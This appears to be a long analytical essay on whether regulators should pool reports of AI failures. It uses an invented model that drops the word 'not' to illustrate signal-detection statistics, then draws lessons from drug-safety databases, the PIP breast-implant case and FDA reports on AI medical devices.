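The expected number of these reports is the model's 240 reports multiplied by the share of all reports in the database that describe dropped words (208 of 10,000), or about 5. The information component is then 1.19. Because its lower limit, 0.21, is above zero, the result counts as a signal.

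### Dividing the reports among four authorities

Suppose the reports are split evenly among four authorities, so that each has 3 reports of dropped words among its 60 about the model, and 49 among its 2,440 about the others. The PRR is still 2.49, but the standard error has doubled, and the interval runs from 0.80 to 7.76. Chi-squared falls to 2.6, and the information component's lower limit falls to −1.07. None of the authorities has a signal, although each holds evidence of the fault.

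Splitting reports evenly among *k* authorities multiplies the standard error by the square root of *k*. With two authorities, each would have 6 reports of dropped words and an interval of 1.11 to 5.56, so both would still detect a signal. With three authorities, neither the interval nor the chi-squared value would meet the threshold for a signal.

Under-reporting does the same damage as scattering. If a single authority received every report, but people had filed only a quarter as many, it would hold 3 out of 60 and 49 out of 2,440, the same figures as each of the four authorities. If people filed twice as many reports, four separate authorities would do as well as two do now. Whether scattering or under-reporting loses more depends on how many reports go missing and how many authorities share the rest.

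That equivalence assumes that people under-report everything equally. If they overlook dropped words regardless of the model, the ratio stays the same and only the interval widens. But if they overlook them mainly in this model's output, perhaps because it writes so fluently, the ratio falls, and merging the databases won't correct it.

The even split is also a worst case. An authority with 4 reports of dropped words among its 60, instead of 3, would have a PRR of 3.32 and an interval of 1.24 to 8.90, which is a signal. If chance decided where each of the 12 reports went, they would split 3-3-3-3 only about 2% of the time, and any other split gives at least one authority 4 or more.

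Splitting reports still does harm, because small databases also produce signals when nothing is wrong. The table gives the chance of a signal in the invented example, with the reports about other models held fixed. A pooled database needs 10 reports of dropped words to produce a signal, while each separate authority needs 4.

| | One pooled database | One particular authority | At least one of the four |
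|---|---|---|---|
| The model is worse (dropped words are 5% of its reports) | 76% | 35% | 82% |
| The model is no worse (2% of its reports, like the others) | 2% | 3% | 12% |

When a fault is real, four separate databases are slightly more likely than a pooled one to produce a signal somewhere. But they also produce about five times as many false alarms, and an authority with 4 reports cannot tell whether it has found a real fault or a false alarm. If it checks with another authority, that authority will probably have no signal even if the fault is real. The false alarms add up because each authority tests many combinations of model and failure. For every 1,000 combinations with nothing wrong and counts like these, a pooled database would produce about 25 false alarms, and the four authorities together about 130.

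Drug researchers have measured how small a database can be before chance associations become a serious problem. *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) took subsets of a global database, shuffled them to break every real link between drug and side effect, and compared how many associations appeared before and after shuffling. It recommends at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for other subsets. It is unclear which of these a bank supervisor's AI reports would more closely resemble. The researchers tested only for false alarms, though they also expect small databases to miss many real problems.

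A small authority can sometimes identify a problem without the statistics. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Uppsala centre linked the asthma drug montelukast to sensitivity to sunlight in 2009 from 16 cases. In 4 of them the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in 2 of those it came back when the patient started again. The database still holds fewer reports of the combination than expected, 31 against 37.

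The AI equivalent would be to run the same document through the model before and after its update. If only the new version drops the "not", one good report may be more useful than the other eleven. This comparison is possible only if someone kept the document and the old version, and the authority asked for them.

### When pooling hides the problem

Reports about a shared fault may go mostly to one regulator. Suppose the health regulator receives 9 of the 12, because discharge letters contain many short negatives, and the other three authorities get one each. The health regulator then has 9 reports of dropped words among its 60 reports about the model. Its PRR is 7.47, with an interval of 3.85 to 14.5, so it can detect the fault from its own reports. An analyst who saw only the pooled figure of 2.49 would greatly underestimate the problem in hospitals.

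Pooling can remove a signal. If the health regulator has 6 reports of dropped words among its 60 and the other authorities have none, the PRR in the health regulator's own data is 4.98 (interval 2.22 to 11.2). The pooled PRR is 1.24 (0.56 to 2.78), which would not prompt an investigation.

In a similar case, pooling reports from young and old patients hid an association between the antibiotic ceftriaxone and hepatitis. Fusaroli and colleagues found 297 reports of hepatitis with ceftriaxone in the global database, fewer than the 350 expected. Among patients over 85, however, there were 31 reports against 13 expected, and the next oldest group also had an excess. The product information now lists hepatitis as a side effect. The same arithmetic applies when the groups are hospitals and banks rather than age groups.

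The obvious remedy is to pool the reports, record where each came from, and analyse them both together and separately. A merged database allows both analyses, while four offices that keep their reports separate can't do the combined one. However, Fusaroli and colleagues point out that each extra analysis adds another chance of a false alarm and that subgroups may be too small to show a real effect.

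A large number of reports about one product can also hide a fault in another, which is called masking. Statins, the cholesterol drugs, cause a muscle breakdown called rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of the reports of it in the global database. Those reports raised the number expected for other drugs so much that the antidepressant venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010. Without the statin reports, it would have stood out in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected.

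A surge of reports about a rival can hide the invented model's signal just as easily. If a newspaper runs a story about a rival model and 300 of its users report dropped words, the share of such reports among other models rises from 2% to almost 5%, and the pooled PRR falls from 2.49 to 1.01. If all 300 had complained to the bank supervisor, the other three authorities' figures would not have changed. Separate databases therefore give some protection against masking, though in the even split those three authorities had no signal to mask.

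### Reports that do not name the model

All these calculations assume that every report names the model. If only one in three does, the pooled database has 80 reports that name it, 4 of them about dropped words. The other 160 reports, including 8 about dropped words, go into the comparison group as if they concerned other models. The PRR hardly changes, at 2.43, but the interval is now 0.93 to 6.38 and chi-squared is 3.4, so there is still no signal even after the authorities merge their databases.

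The same numbers apply to a common-cause failure. Suppose the hospital, bank and recruitment products that contain the model each attract 80 reports, 4 of them about dropped words. An analyst who tests one product at a time gets a PRR of 2.43 for each and no signal. Each product's comparison group includes the other two, so the fault also raises the rate it is compared against. Only an analyst who knows that the three products share a model would know to combine their 12 reports of dropped words.

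The authorities also need common names for failures. Suppose each of the four authorities files reports of dropped words under a different heading, such as "documentation error" at one and "inaccurate personal data" at another. A search of the merged database under any one heading then finds 3 reports out of 240 for the model and 49 out of 9,760 for the rest. The PRR is again 2.49, with an interval of 0.78 to 7.93, slightly wider than each authority had before the merger.

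Drug databases use a detailed medical dictionary, but splitting reports among its terms can still hide a problem. For tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment that can weaken the immune system, Fusaroli and colleagues found 3 reports under "respiratory tract infection", where 2 were expected. When they searched a wider group of terms that included pneumonia and sinusitis, they found 109 reports where 83 were expected, a clear excess.

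Grouping reports under broader headings can hide a problem. With the psoriasis drug efalizumab, the broad headings for nerve damage showed no clear excess, but two specific diagnoses did. One had 10 reports against 2 expected, and the other had 3 against 0.1. A dictionary of AI failures would have to be usable at several levels of detail, and its compilers would have to guess in advance which distinctions matter.

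### Counting one event several times

Duplicate reports can create a false signal. Suppose the model is no worse than the others and only 5 of its 240 reports describe dropped words, the number expected by chance. If each of those 5 events reaches the merged database three times, from the hospital, the vendor and the patient, the database will hold 15 such reports out of 250. The PRR is then 2.99 and the interval is 1.79 to 4.97, which would be a strong signal if the 15 reports described 15 separate events.

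Merging databases brings such copies together and makes it possible to find them. If the three copies sit with three authorities, each authority counts the event once and none can tell that the others have counted the same one. The authorities could calculate a pooled PRR by each sending only its four counts, without exchanging reports, but those counts would not reveal duplicates.

*A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of vigiMatch, the program that looks for duplicates in the World Health Organization's global database. It mentions duplicates that arise when people report twice, when nobody links a follow-up report to the original, and when several organisations copy a case from the same scientific article.

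The database held 44 million reports in January 2026, which makes nearly a thousand trillion possible pairs. The program therefore compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and one broad category of side effect. It then scores how well details such as age, sex and dates agree. For several of these details the score is based on a likelihood ratio:

score = log [probability of these two entries if the reports describe one event ÷ probability if they describe unrelated events]

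A match on a rare detail is stronger evidence that two reports describe the same event than a match on a common one. Suppose, for simplicity, that true duplicates always agree and that a share *p* of all reports has a particular entry. Two duplicates both have that entry with probability *p*, and two unrelated reports both have it with probability *p*², so a match multiplies the odds that the reports are duplicates by *p* ÷ *p*², or 1/*p*. Agreement on the patient's sex about doubles the odds, and agreement on the exact day of the year multiplies them by 365.

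Duplicate reports often differ because someone mistypes an age or describes a symptom differently. Probabilistic matching therefore subtracts points for a mismatch instead of rejecting the pair, and it subtracts fewer points for details that often differ between true duplicates. In the new version, a classifier trained on known duplicates and non-duplicates uses all the scores to determine whether two reports are duplicates.

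The program is useful but far from perfect. For medicines, 54% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates, compared with 41% for the older version. It found 40% to 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set, while the older version found 24% to 53%. For vaccines, 92% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* therefore calls the flagged reports suspected duplicates, and the Centre's system keeps the most complete report from each group.

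AI reports would be harder to match in some ways. If half of all reports named the same popular model, the fact that two reports both named it would only double the odds that they described the same incident. And if a hospital's report named the product while the vendor's named the model inside it, a program that required a shared name would never compare the two.

The matcher could also delete evidence. Barrett and colleagues warn that very similar reports are not necessarily duplicates, especially when a vaccination campaign reaches many similar people within a few days. A faulty model update can also produce many similar reports at once. Forty clinics might report the same missing word on the same morning, and a program that mistook those reports for copies of one event would discard most of the evidence of a common-cause failure.

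Reports of different events can also come from one source. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports linking the cancer drug docetaxel to an inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. Almost all listed the same seven complaints and probably came from a single lawsuit. With reports of that kind removed, 67 remained, fewer than the 97 expected. An organised campaign against an AI company could produce a similar cluster of reports.

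### Rules for when to group incidents

Statistical screening needs at least hundreds of reports. For rarer and more serious events, an authority might instead use a trigger, a rule for deciding when an incident deserves attention at a higher level. Gomez and colleagues tested criteria of this kind, starting with 27 candidates and keeping eight. An official applies the criteria in order, first asking whether AI caused the incident. Depending on the answers, the official escalates the incident for international coordination, sends an alert or discards it.

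Under the fourth criterion, the official checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period and, if so, assesses them as one. The shared cause may be technical, or it may lie in what the model can do or in the circumstances of its use. DORA's detailed rules already require something similar of financial firms, which must add together related technology incidents with the same root cause. This EU rule applies only to the financial sector.

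For each of their ten test incidents, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. Then they changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. Five incidents ended in escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded.

Two of the five, the Grok deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, passed only as groups of incidents. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. The paper is a little inconsistent about these two, because it also reports that on a scale with numerical thresholds, neither was severe enough in any single category of harm. Both scored just below the threshold in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine them. Grouping incidents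 is evidently not enough if the authority then measures the group with a scale designed for single events.

The deepfakes came from one company's product, so that company could have seen the pattern on its own. The psychological harm involved several developers, each of which can see only its own users' conversations. A pattern that is weak in each company's data may be strong when the data are combined, just as 3 reports at each of four authorities add up to 12. Gomez and colleagues therefore conclude that triggers based on patterns need data from several developers, which they think companies could share in anonymised form.

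OpenAI and Anthropic would have to count the same thing before anyone could add their figures together. OpenAI counted users with signs of a mental health emergency, whereas Anthropic counted conversations that might undermine a person's own judgement or agency, and the two categories only partly overlap.

Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered one of the patterns, a group of influence operations funded by Russia's military intelligence service. According to the paper, developers' own data would not have revealed the connection, so even complete data from every developer would not have been enough to find it.

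The researchers used only ten incidents, which they chose and judged themselves, so their results cannot show how often the criteria would raise false alarms in daily use. Neither kind of calculation shows how real AI failures are distributed among authorities. The twelve invented reports could be split 3-3-3-3 or 9-1-1-1 among four authorities, and the case for pooling is much stronger if the split is even. Someone would have to trace one fault through several authorities' files to find out which split is closer to reality.

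Detecting a pattern also does not oblige anyone to act on it. In one of the ten cases, OpenAI's internal systems had allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case did not meet the criteria because AI had not caused the shooting and had only provided a chance to foresee it.

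## What drug-safety databases show about pooling reports

Medicines regulators have pooled safety reports across borders since 1968. Their experience shows what pooling can achieve, at least for one kind of product.

### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, and it caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 children. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia each linked the drug to the defects without any database. The defects were so rare and distinctive that a doctor who saw a few cases could tell something was wrong.

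News of thalidomide's danger travelled slowly. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany in November 1961, but Canadian pharmacies sold it until March 1962, and it stayed on the Japanese market even longer. Its name also varied by country, so a Canadian doctor who read about Contergan, the German brand, might not have known that Kevadon was the same drug. A shared database could have warned the countries that had not yet heard, even if it might not have uncovered the harm much sooner.

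Governments responded by setting up schemes for doctors to report suspected side effects. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* dates the international programme to 1968. Its database, VigiBase, now takes reports from more than 160 countries, and about a fifth of the reports concern vaccines, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database.

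### How a report travels

A nurse in Lyon who suspects that a drug has damaged a patient's liver can tell the French authorities or the company that makes it. Either way, the report should reach EudraVigilance, the database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run since 2001. If the nurse tells the company, it sends the report to EudraVigilance, which forwards a copy to the national authority. EudraVigilance also sends reports of reactions in the EU to the WHO's centre in Uppsala, which adds them to VigiBase. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts about 1.77 million reports that year on medicines already on sale. The senders included national authorities and 1,174 companies, and EMA forwarded 658,743 reports to the WHO.

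American reports about medicines go to FAERS, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and reports about vaccines go to a separate one called VAERS. Many reports of both kinds also reach VigiBase. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) matched the databases and found that VigiBase and FAERS share about 11.1 million reports, more than half of all those in FAERS.

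People can therefore report through whichever route they know, and most of the evidence still ends up in one place. The drawback is more duplicate reports. To limit them, EMA reads medical journals on the companies' behalf. Otherwise, every company that sold a drug might file its own report of the same published case. The service recorded more than 58,000 cases in its first ten years.

### Formats, dictionaries and a committee

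Computers can combine these reports because the senders use a common format, ICH E2B, written by an international council of regulators and drug companies. It has fixed fields for the patient's age and sex, the drugs, the reactions and the dates. The FDA moved to structured electronic reporting in 1997, almost thirty years after the WHO programme began. Panajotovikj and Mestres found little overlap between FAERS and VigiBase among reports from before that year. Some of those reports may have reached both databases in forms too different to match.

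Drug regulators also use a common vocabulary for harms, the medical dictionary MedDRA, which arranges reactions in five levels, from very specific terms up to whole organ systems. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes ready-made groups of terms for important topics. Analysts need these groups because two doctors may describe the same lung disease differently.

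VigiBase uses a drug dictionary called WHODrug. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* explains that WHODrug links each product to an international classification of medicines. The EU keeps its own register of products, which had 1,434,187 entries at the end of 2025. An analyst can look up which brands contain the same ingredient and count their reports together, which no one could have done for Contergan and Kevadon in 1961. No comparable register lists the AI products that contain a given model, so an analyst could not group reports this way for the hospital, bank and recruitment tools that drop the word "not".

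People who send drug-safety reports often leave out information the form asks for. Only 53.8% of FAERS reports give the patient's sex and 60.4% the age, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. Since 2015, senders have become more likely to fill in the reason for taking the drug, but the share of FAERS reports that give it as "unknown" has also risen, from 15.5% to 34.0%. People filling in an AI incident form could easily write "unknown" in the box for the model's name.

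The EU also assigns responsibility for reviewing the reports. EMA monitors the medicines that the EU authorises centrally, and national authorities have agreed which country leads the monitoring of 1,695 other substances. In 2025 EMA's system produced 14,555 statistical summaries covering 2,799 substances, some monthly and others every three or six months. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, a group of experts, must assess all confirmed signals.

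Most statistical findings do not become confirmed safety signals. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, 33 from EMA and 27 from national authorities. If the 33 all came from that year's reviews, fewer than 3% of the potential signals were confirmed. Of the 60, 26 led to new information for doctors and patients, 12 needed only routine monitoring, 21 were still open at the end of the year, and one led to a formal review. The committee also examined hospital admissions among elderly people who had received a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, and EMA says its database played a central role in that assessment.

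People do much of this filtering. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes the process at the Uppsala centre. Computers first pick out pairs of drug and reaction, assessors discard those that are already well known or have a more obvious explanation, and experts then read the remaining case reports closely. The expert stage matters because large databases can mislead too. Early analyses found unexpectedly many reports of the nerve disease ALS among people taking statins, but *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* reports that the FDA and later researchers found no increase in risk.

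About 85% of the signals that the European committee assessed in 2025 drew on EudraVigilance data, so regulators evidently use the pooled reports. The figure does not show how many of those signals a national database would have missed.

From 2018 to 2025, the EU also ran a pilot in which drug companies monitored EudraVigilance themselves and notified regulators of any signals. The companies sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Perhaps regulators had already found most of the signals, or perhaps companies did not look very hard for faults in their own products. The reason matters to anyone who expects AI developers to find shared faults in pooled data.

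### Whether the larger database finds more

PROTECT, a European research project, tested 15 detection methods in seven databases. Four were owned by companies, one was national and two were international. For 220 products with known side effects, the researchers checked month by month which side effects each method flagged. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that the choice of statistic mattered so little that analysts could pick whichever was easiest to use. The threshold for declaring a signal mattered a great deal. The same method also did better in some databases than in others, so a regulator that borrowed a threshold from medicine would have to test it again on its AI reports.

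Panajotovikj and Mestres compared the drug-reaction pairs flagged in four databases, including JADER, Japan's national database. They counted a pair if it had at least five reports and the whole 95% interval of its proportional reporting ratio was above 1. They excluded reports on COVID-19 vaccines.

| Database | Reports after removing duplicates | Pairs flagged | Share of all its pairs | Flagged in no other database |
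|---|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | 34.0 million | 1,203,070 | 16.1% | 306,806 |
| FAERS | 20.2 million | 1,616,441 | 21.1% | 726,428 |
| VAERS | 1.0 million | 107,390 | 11.0% | 58,961 |
| JADER | 0.9 million | 96,174 | 9.8% | 12,516 |

Of about two million flagged pairs, 54.6% appeared in only one database. Some of that is unsurprising, since VAERS deals almost entirely with vaccines and the others mostly with medicines. But VigiBase flagged a quarter fewer pairs than FAERS despite having about two-thirds more reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest that mixing reports from countries with different reporting habits may dilute the associations. For example, consumers file more than half of FAERS reports, while physicians file 70.5% of Japan's.

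VigiBase may also flag fewer pairs because it raises fewer false alarms. The comparison does not show whether it does, because the flagged pairs were not checked against known side effects, as they were in PROTECT.

The same doubt applies to the 12,516 pairs that only the Japanese database, JADER, flagged, about 13% of all the pairs it flagged. Some may be real effects that matter more in Japan, where 42.3% of the reports that give an age concern people aged 75 or over. But chance alone puts the whole interval above 1 for about one unrelated pair in forty, and JADER holds nearly a million pairs. Many have too few reports to count, so the number of false alarms would be well below 25,000 but could still be a large part of the 12,516.

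Studies of single drugs and diseases show how much a small database can miss. For the cancer drug entrectinib, *Safety profile of entrectinib in NSCLC* found 58 signals only in the American database, FAERS, 8 only in the Japanese database, JADER, and 23 in both. An analyst with only the Japanese reports would have seen 31 of the 89 signals. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* examined the 50 drugs most often mentioned in FAERS reports of diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance, excluding drugs that treat it. Few of the 50 passed a strict test in the Japanese data. Japan may have had too few reports, or some of the American signals may have been false.

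Small national databases are fairly reliable in what they do flag. In *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets*, shuffled reports produced fewer than 15% as many associations as the real data in all 110 countries tested. In three countries examined more closely, at times when their databases were small, 87% to 100% of the flagged combinations were known side effects. These results are better than the invented AI example would suggest, but regulators learn little from rediscovering side effects they already know.

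Pooling has a clearer advantage when the exposure is rare. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* looked for bleeding in patients who took a cancer drug with a blood thinner. Few patients take both, so any one country would have too few informative reports, and the researchers used VigiBase. An unusual combination of AI model and task may pose the same problem.

Analysts can also get more out of a pooled database by dividing it into subgroups. PROTECT found that testing each age group or country of origin separately worked better than merging the groups' results into one adjusted figure. *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023) tried separate tests on American data. One test of all the reports together produced 58 signals, while separate tests by age produced 78. The tests by age caught more of the true side effects, and a larger share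 of their signals were true. Dividing the reports by seriousness worked less well than testing them all together, and produced only 50 signals. Analysts therefore have to find out by trial which divisions help.

### How many reports never arrive

All of these databases record only a small part of the harm that medicines cause. The standard estimate comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which compared reports with the reactions researchers found by monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94% (cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*).

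Losing 94% of reports at random widens the uncertainty about as much as dividing a complete set evenly among 17 authorities would. European pharmacovigilance still finds dozens of confirmed signals a year despite this loss, because millions of people take the same medicines and the same reactions keep recurring.

Even life-threatening drug reactions can go unreported. A Canadian study counted 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and only 4% had reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions in 81 patients. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives both figures. One centre is weak evidence about a whole country, but the contrast suggests that under-reporting depends partly on local practice, which a hospital or regulator could change.

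Pooling reports does not help when nobody recognises a reaction, for example because a doctor mistakes it for the disease. In a Finnish survey of 132 health professionals, 38% admitted that they had not always reported suspected reactions. Of another group, who had never reported any, 78% said they would have done so if they had recognised one, according to *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*. AI failures may be even easier to overlook, since a patient can see a rash, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved.

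### Breast implants and the slow pooling of device reports

Europe has been much slower to pool reports about medical devices. The best-known failure there involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap silicone not approved for medical use. The French regulator noticed a rise in reports of ruptures, inspected the factory in March 2010 and stopped sales. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British government review later concluded that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands.

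PIP avoided detection at the factory through fraud, for which a French court convicted its founder in 2013. The company knew when the auditors from its German certification body were coming and hid the unapproved silicone. But surgeons could still see the ruptured implants when they operated.

Under-reporting probably did more to delay the discovery. Implants of every brand sometimes rupture, often years after the operation and without symptoms, so a surgeon who replaced one had little reason to suspect the manufacturer. Regulators also couldn't judge whether there were too many ruptures without knowing how many implants women had received, and the sales figures came from the company. The rupture rate was at least twice the usual one, so a large country could have found the problem from its own reports if surgeons had filed them and someone had counted the implants.

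Scattering may still have delayed detection. PIP exported most of its implants, and each country's authority collected its own reports. A European database could have combined them, perhaps early enough to prompt an inspection a year or two sooner, though nobody can test that. The database would also have needed product names that reliably identified the implants. A Dutch company sold PIP implants under its own brand, M-Implants, so a search for PIP would have missed ruptures of identical implants. Many women could not find out which brand they had.

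To address both problems, the EU's 2017 device law introduced a unique identifier for each device and a shared database called EUDAMED. According to Morgan Lewis' *Date Set for Mandatory Application of European Database on Medical Devices* (2025), the database was repeatedly delayed, which also held up other parts of the law, such as joint assessment of clinical studies. Four parts of EUDAMED became compulsory on 28 May 2026. The Austrian regulator BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025) lists them as registers of companies, devices and certificates, and a section where authorities record their market surveillance.

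The first four parts of the database became compulsory six months after the Commission declared them functional. The part for incident reports was not among them, and Osborne Clarke expected companies to keep reporting through national systems until it was ready. In December 2025 the certification body BSI reported that the Commission expected to declare this part functional in the third quarter of 2026. If that happens on time and the same six-month gap applies, shared incident reporting will become compulsory no earlier than 2027, about seventeen years after the inspection at PIP.

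### How far the comparison with AI holds

Reports about a drug can accumulate for decades because the drug stays the same. A warfarin tablet from 2026 contains the same substance as one from 1996. But a developer may change an AI model several times a year without changing its name, so the version that caused a fault may be gone by the time an authority has twelve reports about it.

Regulators can also estimate how many people take a drug. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) estimated under-reporting for two eye medicines by comparing the rate of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in ordinary reports with the rate in a study that actively looked for reactions. AI companies know how often customers use their models but seldom publish figures detailed enough for such a calculation.

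The way regulators handle vaccines and biological medicines (those made from living cells or organisms) partly answers both objections. These products can vary from one batch to the next, so regulators track batches. European rules call for reports about biological medicines to include the product name and batch number, although reporters often leave out the batch number. The AI equivalent would be the exact model version and the time of the failure. A developer's logs may record both automatically, whereas a doctor usually can't identify a vial's batch after throwing it away. But the logs belong to the developer, and the hospital that files the report may never see them.

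Regulators have traced a shared ingredient this way before. In early 2008 a children's hospital in St Louis noticed and reported severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Investigators linked the reactions to heparin, a blood thinner, and then to a contaminated ingredient from China used in several companies' products in a number of countries. Manufacturers' records of where their ingredients came from helped establish how far the contamination had spread, but few buyers of AI products have similar records.

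Two databases may not be comparable even when both record product names accurately. *National Pharmacovigilance Assessment of Oral Adverse Events Following COVID-19 Vaccination in Germany* cites a study of vaccines against rotavirus, which causes stomach infections. One brand accounted for 86.2% of the reports in the American database, and a different brand for 67.7% of those in VigiBase. An analyst who compared the databases without separating the brands could mistake a difference between vaccines for a difference between countries. Comparing reports of AI failures from hospitals and banks could mislead in the same way if the two sectors mostly use different models.

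Masking could be severe if one AI product dominates the reports, as a popular chatbot might. COVID-19 vaccines account for 57.8% of reports in VAERS, and Panajotovikj and Mestres had to remove them to see the other patterns.

The nature of the harm is a harder problem. Liver damage is the same in Lyon and Osaka, and doctors in both cities have learned to recognise it. MedDRA is a dictionary of harms, and a similar one for AI would separate the hospital's reports of the dropped "not" from the bank's, because the same error led to different harms. A dictionary of failures could group them together, but the people filing reports would need to know enough about the software to use it.

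Drug databases pool reports from many countries but only from one kind of authority. Medicines agencies ask much the same question everywhere, and they had reasons to agree on forms and vocabulary. No one has shown that a health regulator and a bank supervisor could do the same, so VigiBase's fifty years of success is stronger evidence that AI reports can be shared between countries than between sectors.

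In 2026 the FDA began a project slightly closer to the second problem, replacing seven databases, which together took in about 6 million reports a year, with a single one for medicines, vaccines, devices, food, cosmetics, tobacco and animal products. The commissioner said in the FDA's announcement that the old systems had "created blind spots in our postmarket surveillance", but the announcement includes no example of a harm missed as a result. The FDA expects the merger to save about $120 million over five years. It planned to have reports on all its products in the system by the end of May, but in July its website still described the merger as under way.

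## What official reports on AI medical devices and vehicles reveal

In the United States, the FDA has for years collected reports of AI failures in medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has done the same for vehicles. Each agency keeps its sector's reports in one place, so if it misses a pattern in them, the reason is probably not that reports are scattered across regulators.

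### Finding the AI reports in the FDA's device database

The FDA keeps device reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or 5 if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants and was later extended to software.

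Device nomenclature has no codes for AI, so an analyst cannot search MAUDE for all the AI reports by code. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, researchers had to adapt their search to each regulator's database and screen the results by hand, because automatic text analysis was not accurate enough. The FDA does publish a list of AI devices, which had 1,247 entries in December 2025 according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026).

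An early search by an Australian team shows how much the number of reports found depends on identifying the product. The team searched MAUDE for 508 devices from published lists, using approval number, manufacturer and name, then read approval documents and marketing material to check that each device used machine learning. It excluded five devices with more than 1,000 reports each, including one with 11,848, because it could not confirm that they used machine learning. It ended up with 266 reports. Including the device with 11,848 would have made the total more than forty times larger. *From model failure to system harm* cites the 266 reports as evidence that AI devices are involved in real harm.

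Later studies searched for more devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* and Babic and colleagues counted reports, while Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted devices with at least one reported problem.

| Study | Period | AI devices considered | Found in the FDA's reports |
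|---|---|---|---|
| Australian team | Reports from January 2015 to October 2021 | 508 | 266 reports about 25 devices |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | Devices cleared from September 1995 to July 2023 | 691 | 489 reports about 36 devices |
| Babic and colleagues | Devices and reports from 2010 to 2023 | 823 | 943 reports in 20 product categories |
| Ren and colleagues | Devices approved from November 1995 to August 2024 | 903 | 52 devices |

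The totals of 489 and 943 are far apart for two studies that cover many of the same devices and years. Different ways of matching reports to devices probably explain much of the gap. Both totals are small for MAUDE. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) retrieved 8,617 reports for just one type of clot-removing catheter.

### What the reports describe

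One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the Australian team's 266 reports, or 69%. Most of the problems were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a part that broke off. The team blamed the algorithm in only 25 reports, about 9% of the total. That share would be at most 30% if the mammography machine's reports were excluded.

How an event is counted depends on who explains it, and manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports. Five people used a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed these events to misuse, because the monitor checks for irregular rhythms and carries a warning that it cannot detect heart attacks. The researchers therefore classified them as problems with how the device was used. Only 18 reports were in this category, but 10 of them involved harm to a patient, compared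 with 33 of the 248 reports about the device itself.

Babic and colleagues found a similar concentration of reports in different products. A laboratory machine that identifies bacteria had 319 reports and a blood-sugar monitor that works with a phone app had 275, together 63% of the total. They also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this contradicts their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories hold 82%. A high number of reports does not show that a product is bad. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers of these two products may just be more diligent about reporting.

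The study does not give the share of reports that involved faults in the algorithm, and the official categories do little to show it. About 91% of the reports are labeled "malfunction", but Babic and colleagues found that many of these described mistakes by users or technicians. Two reports are labeled "death", but nothing in either connected the death to the device. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts.

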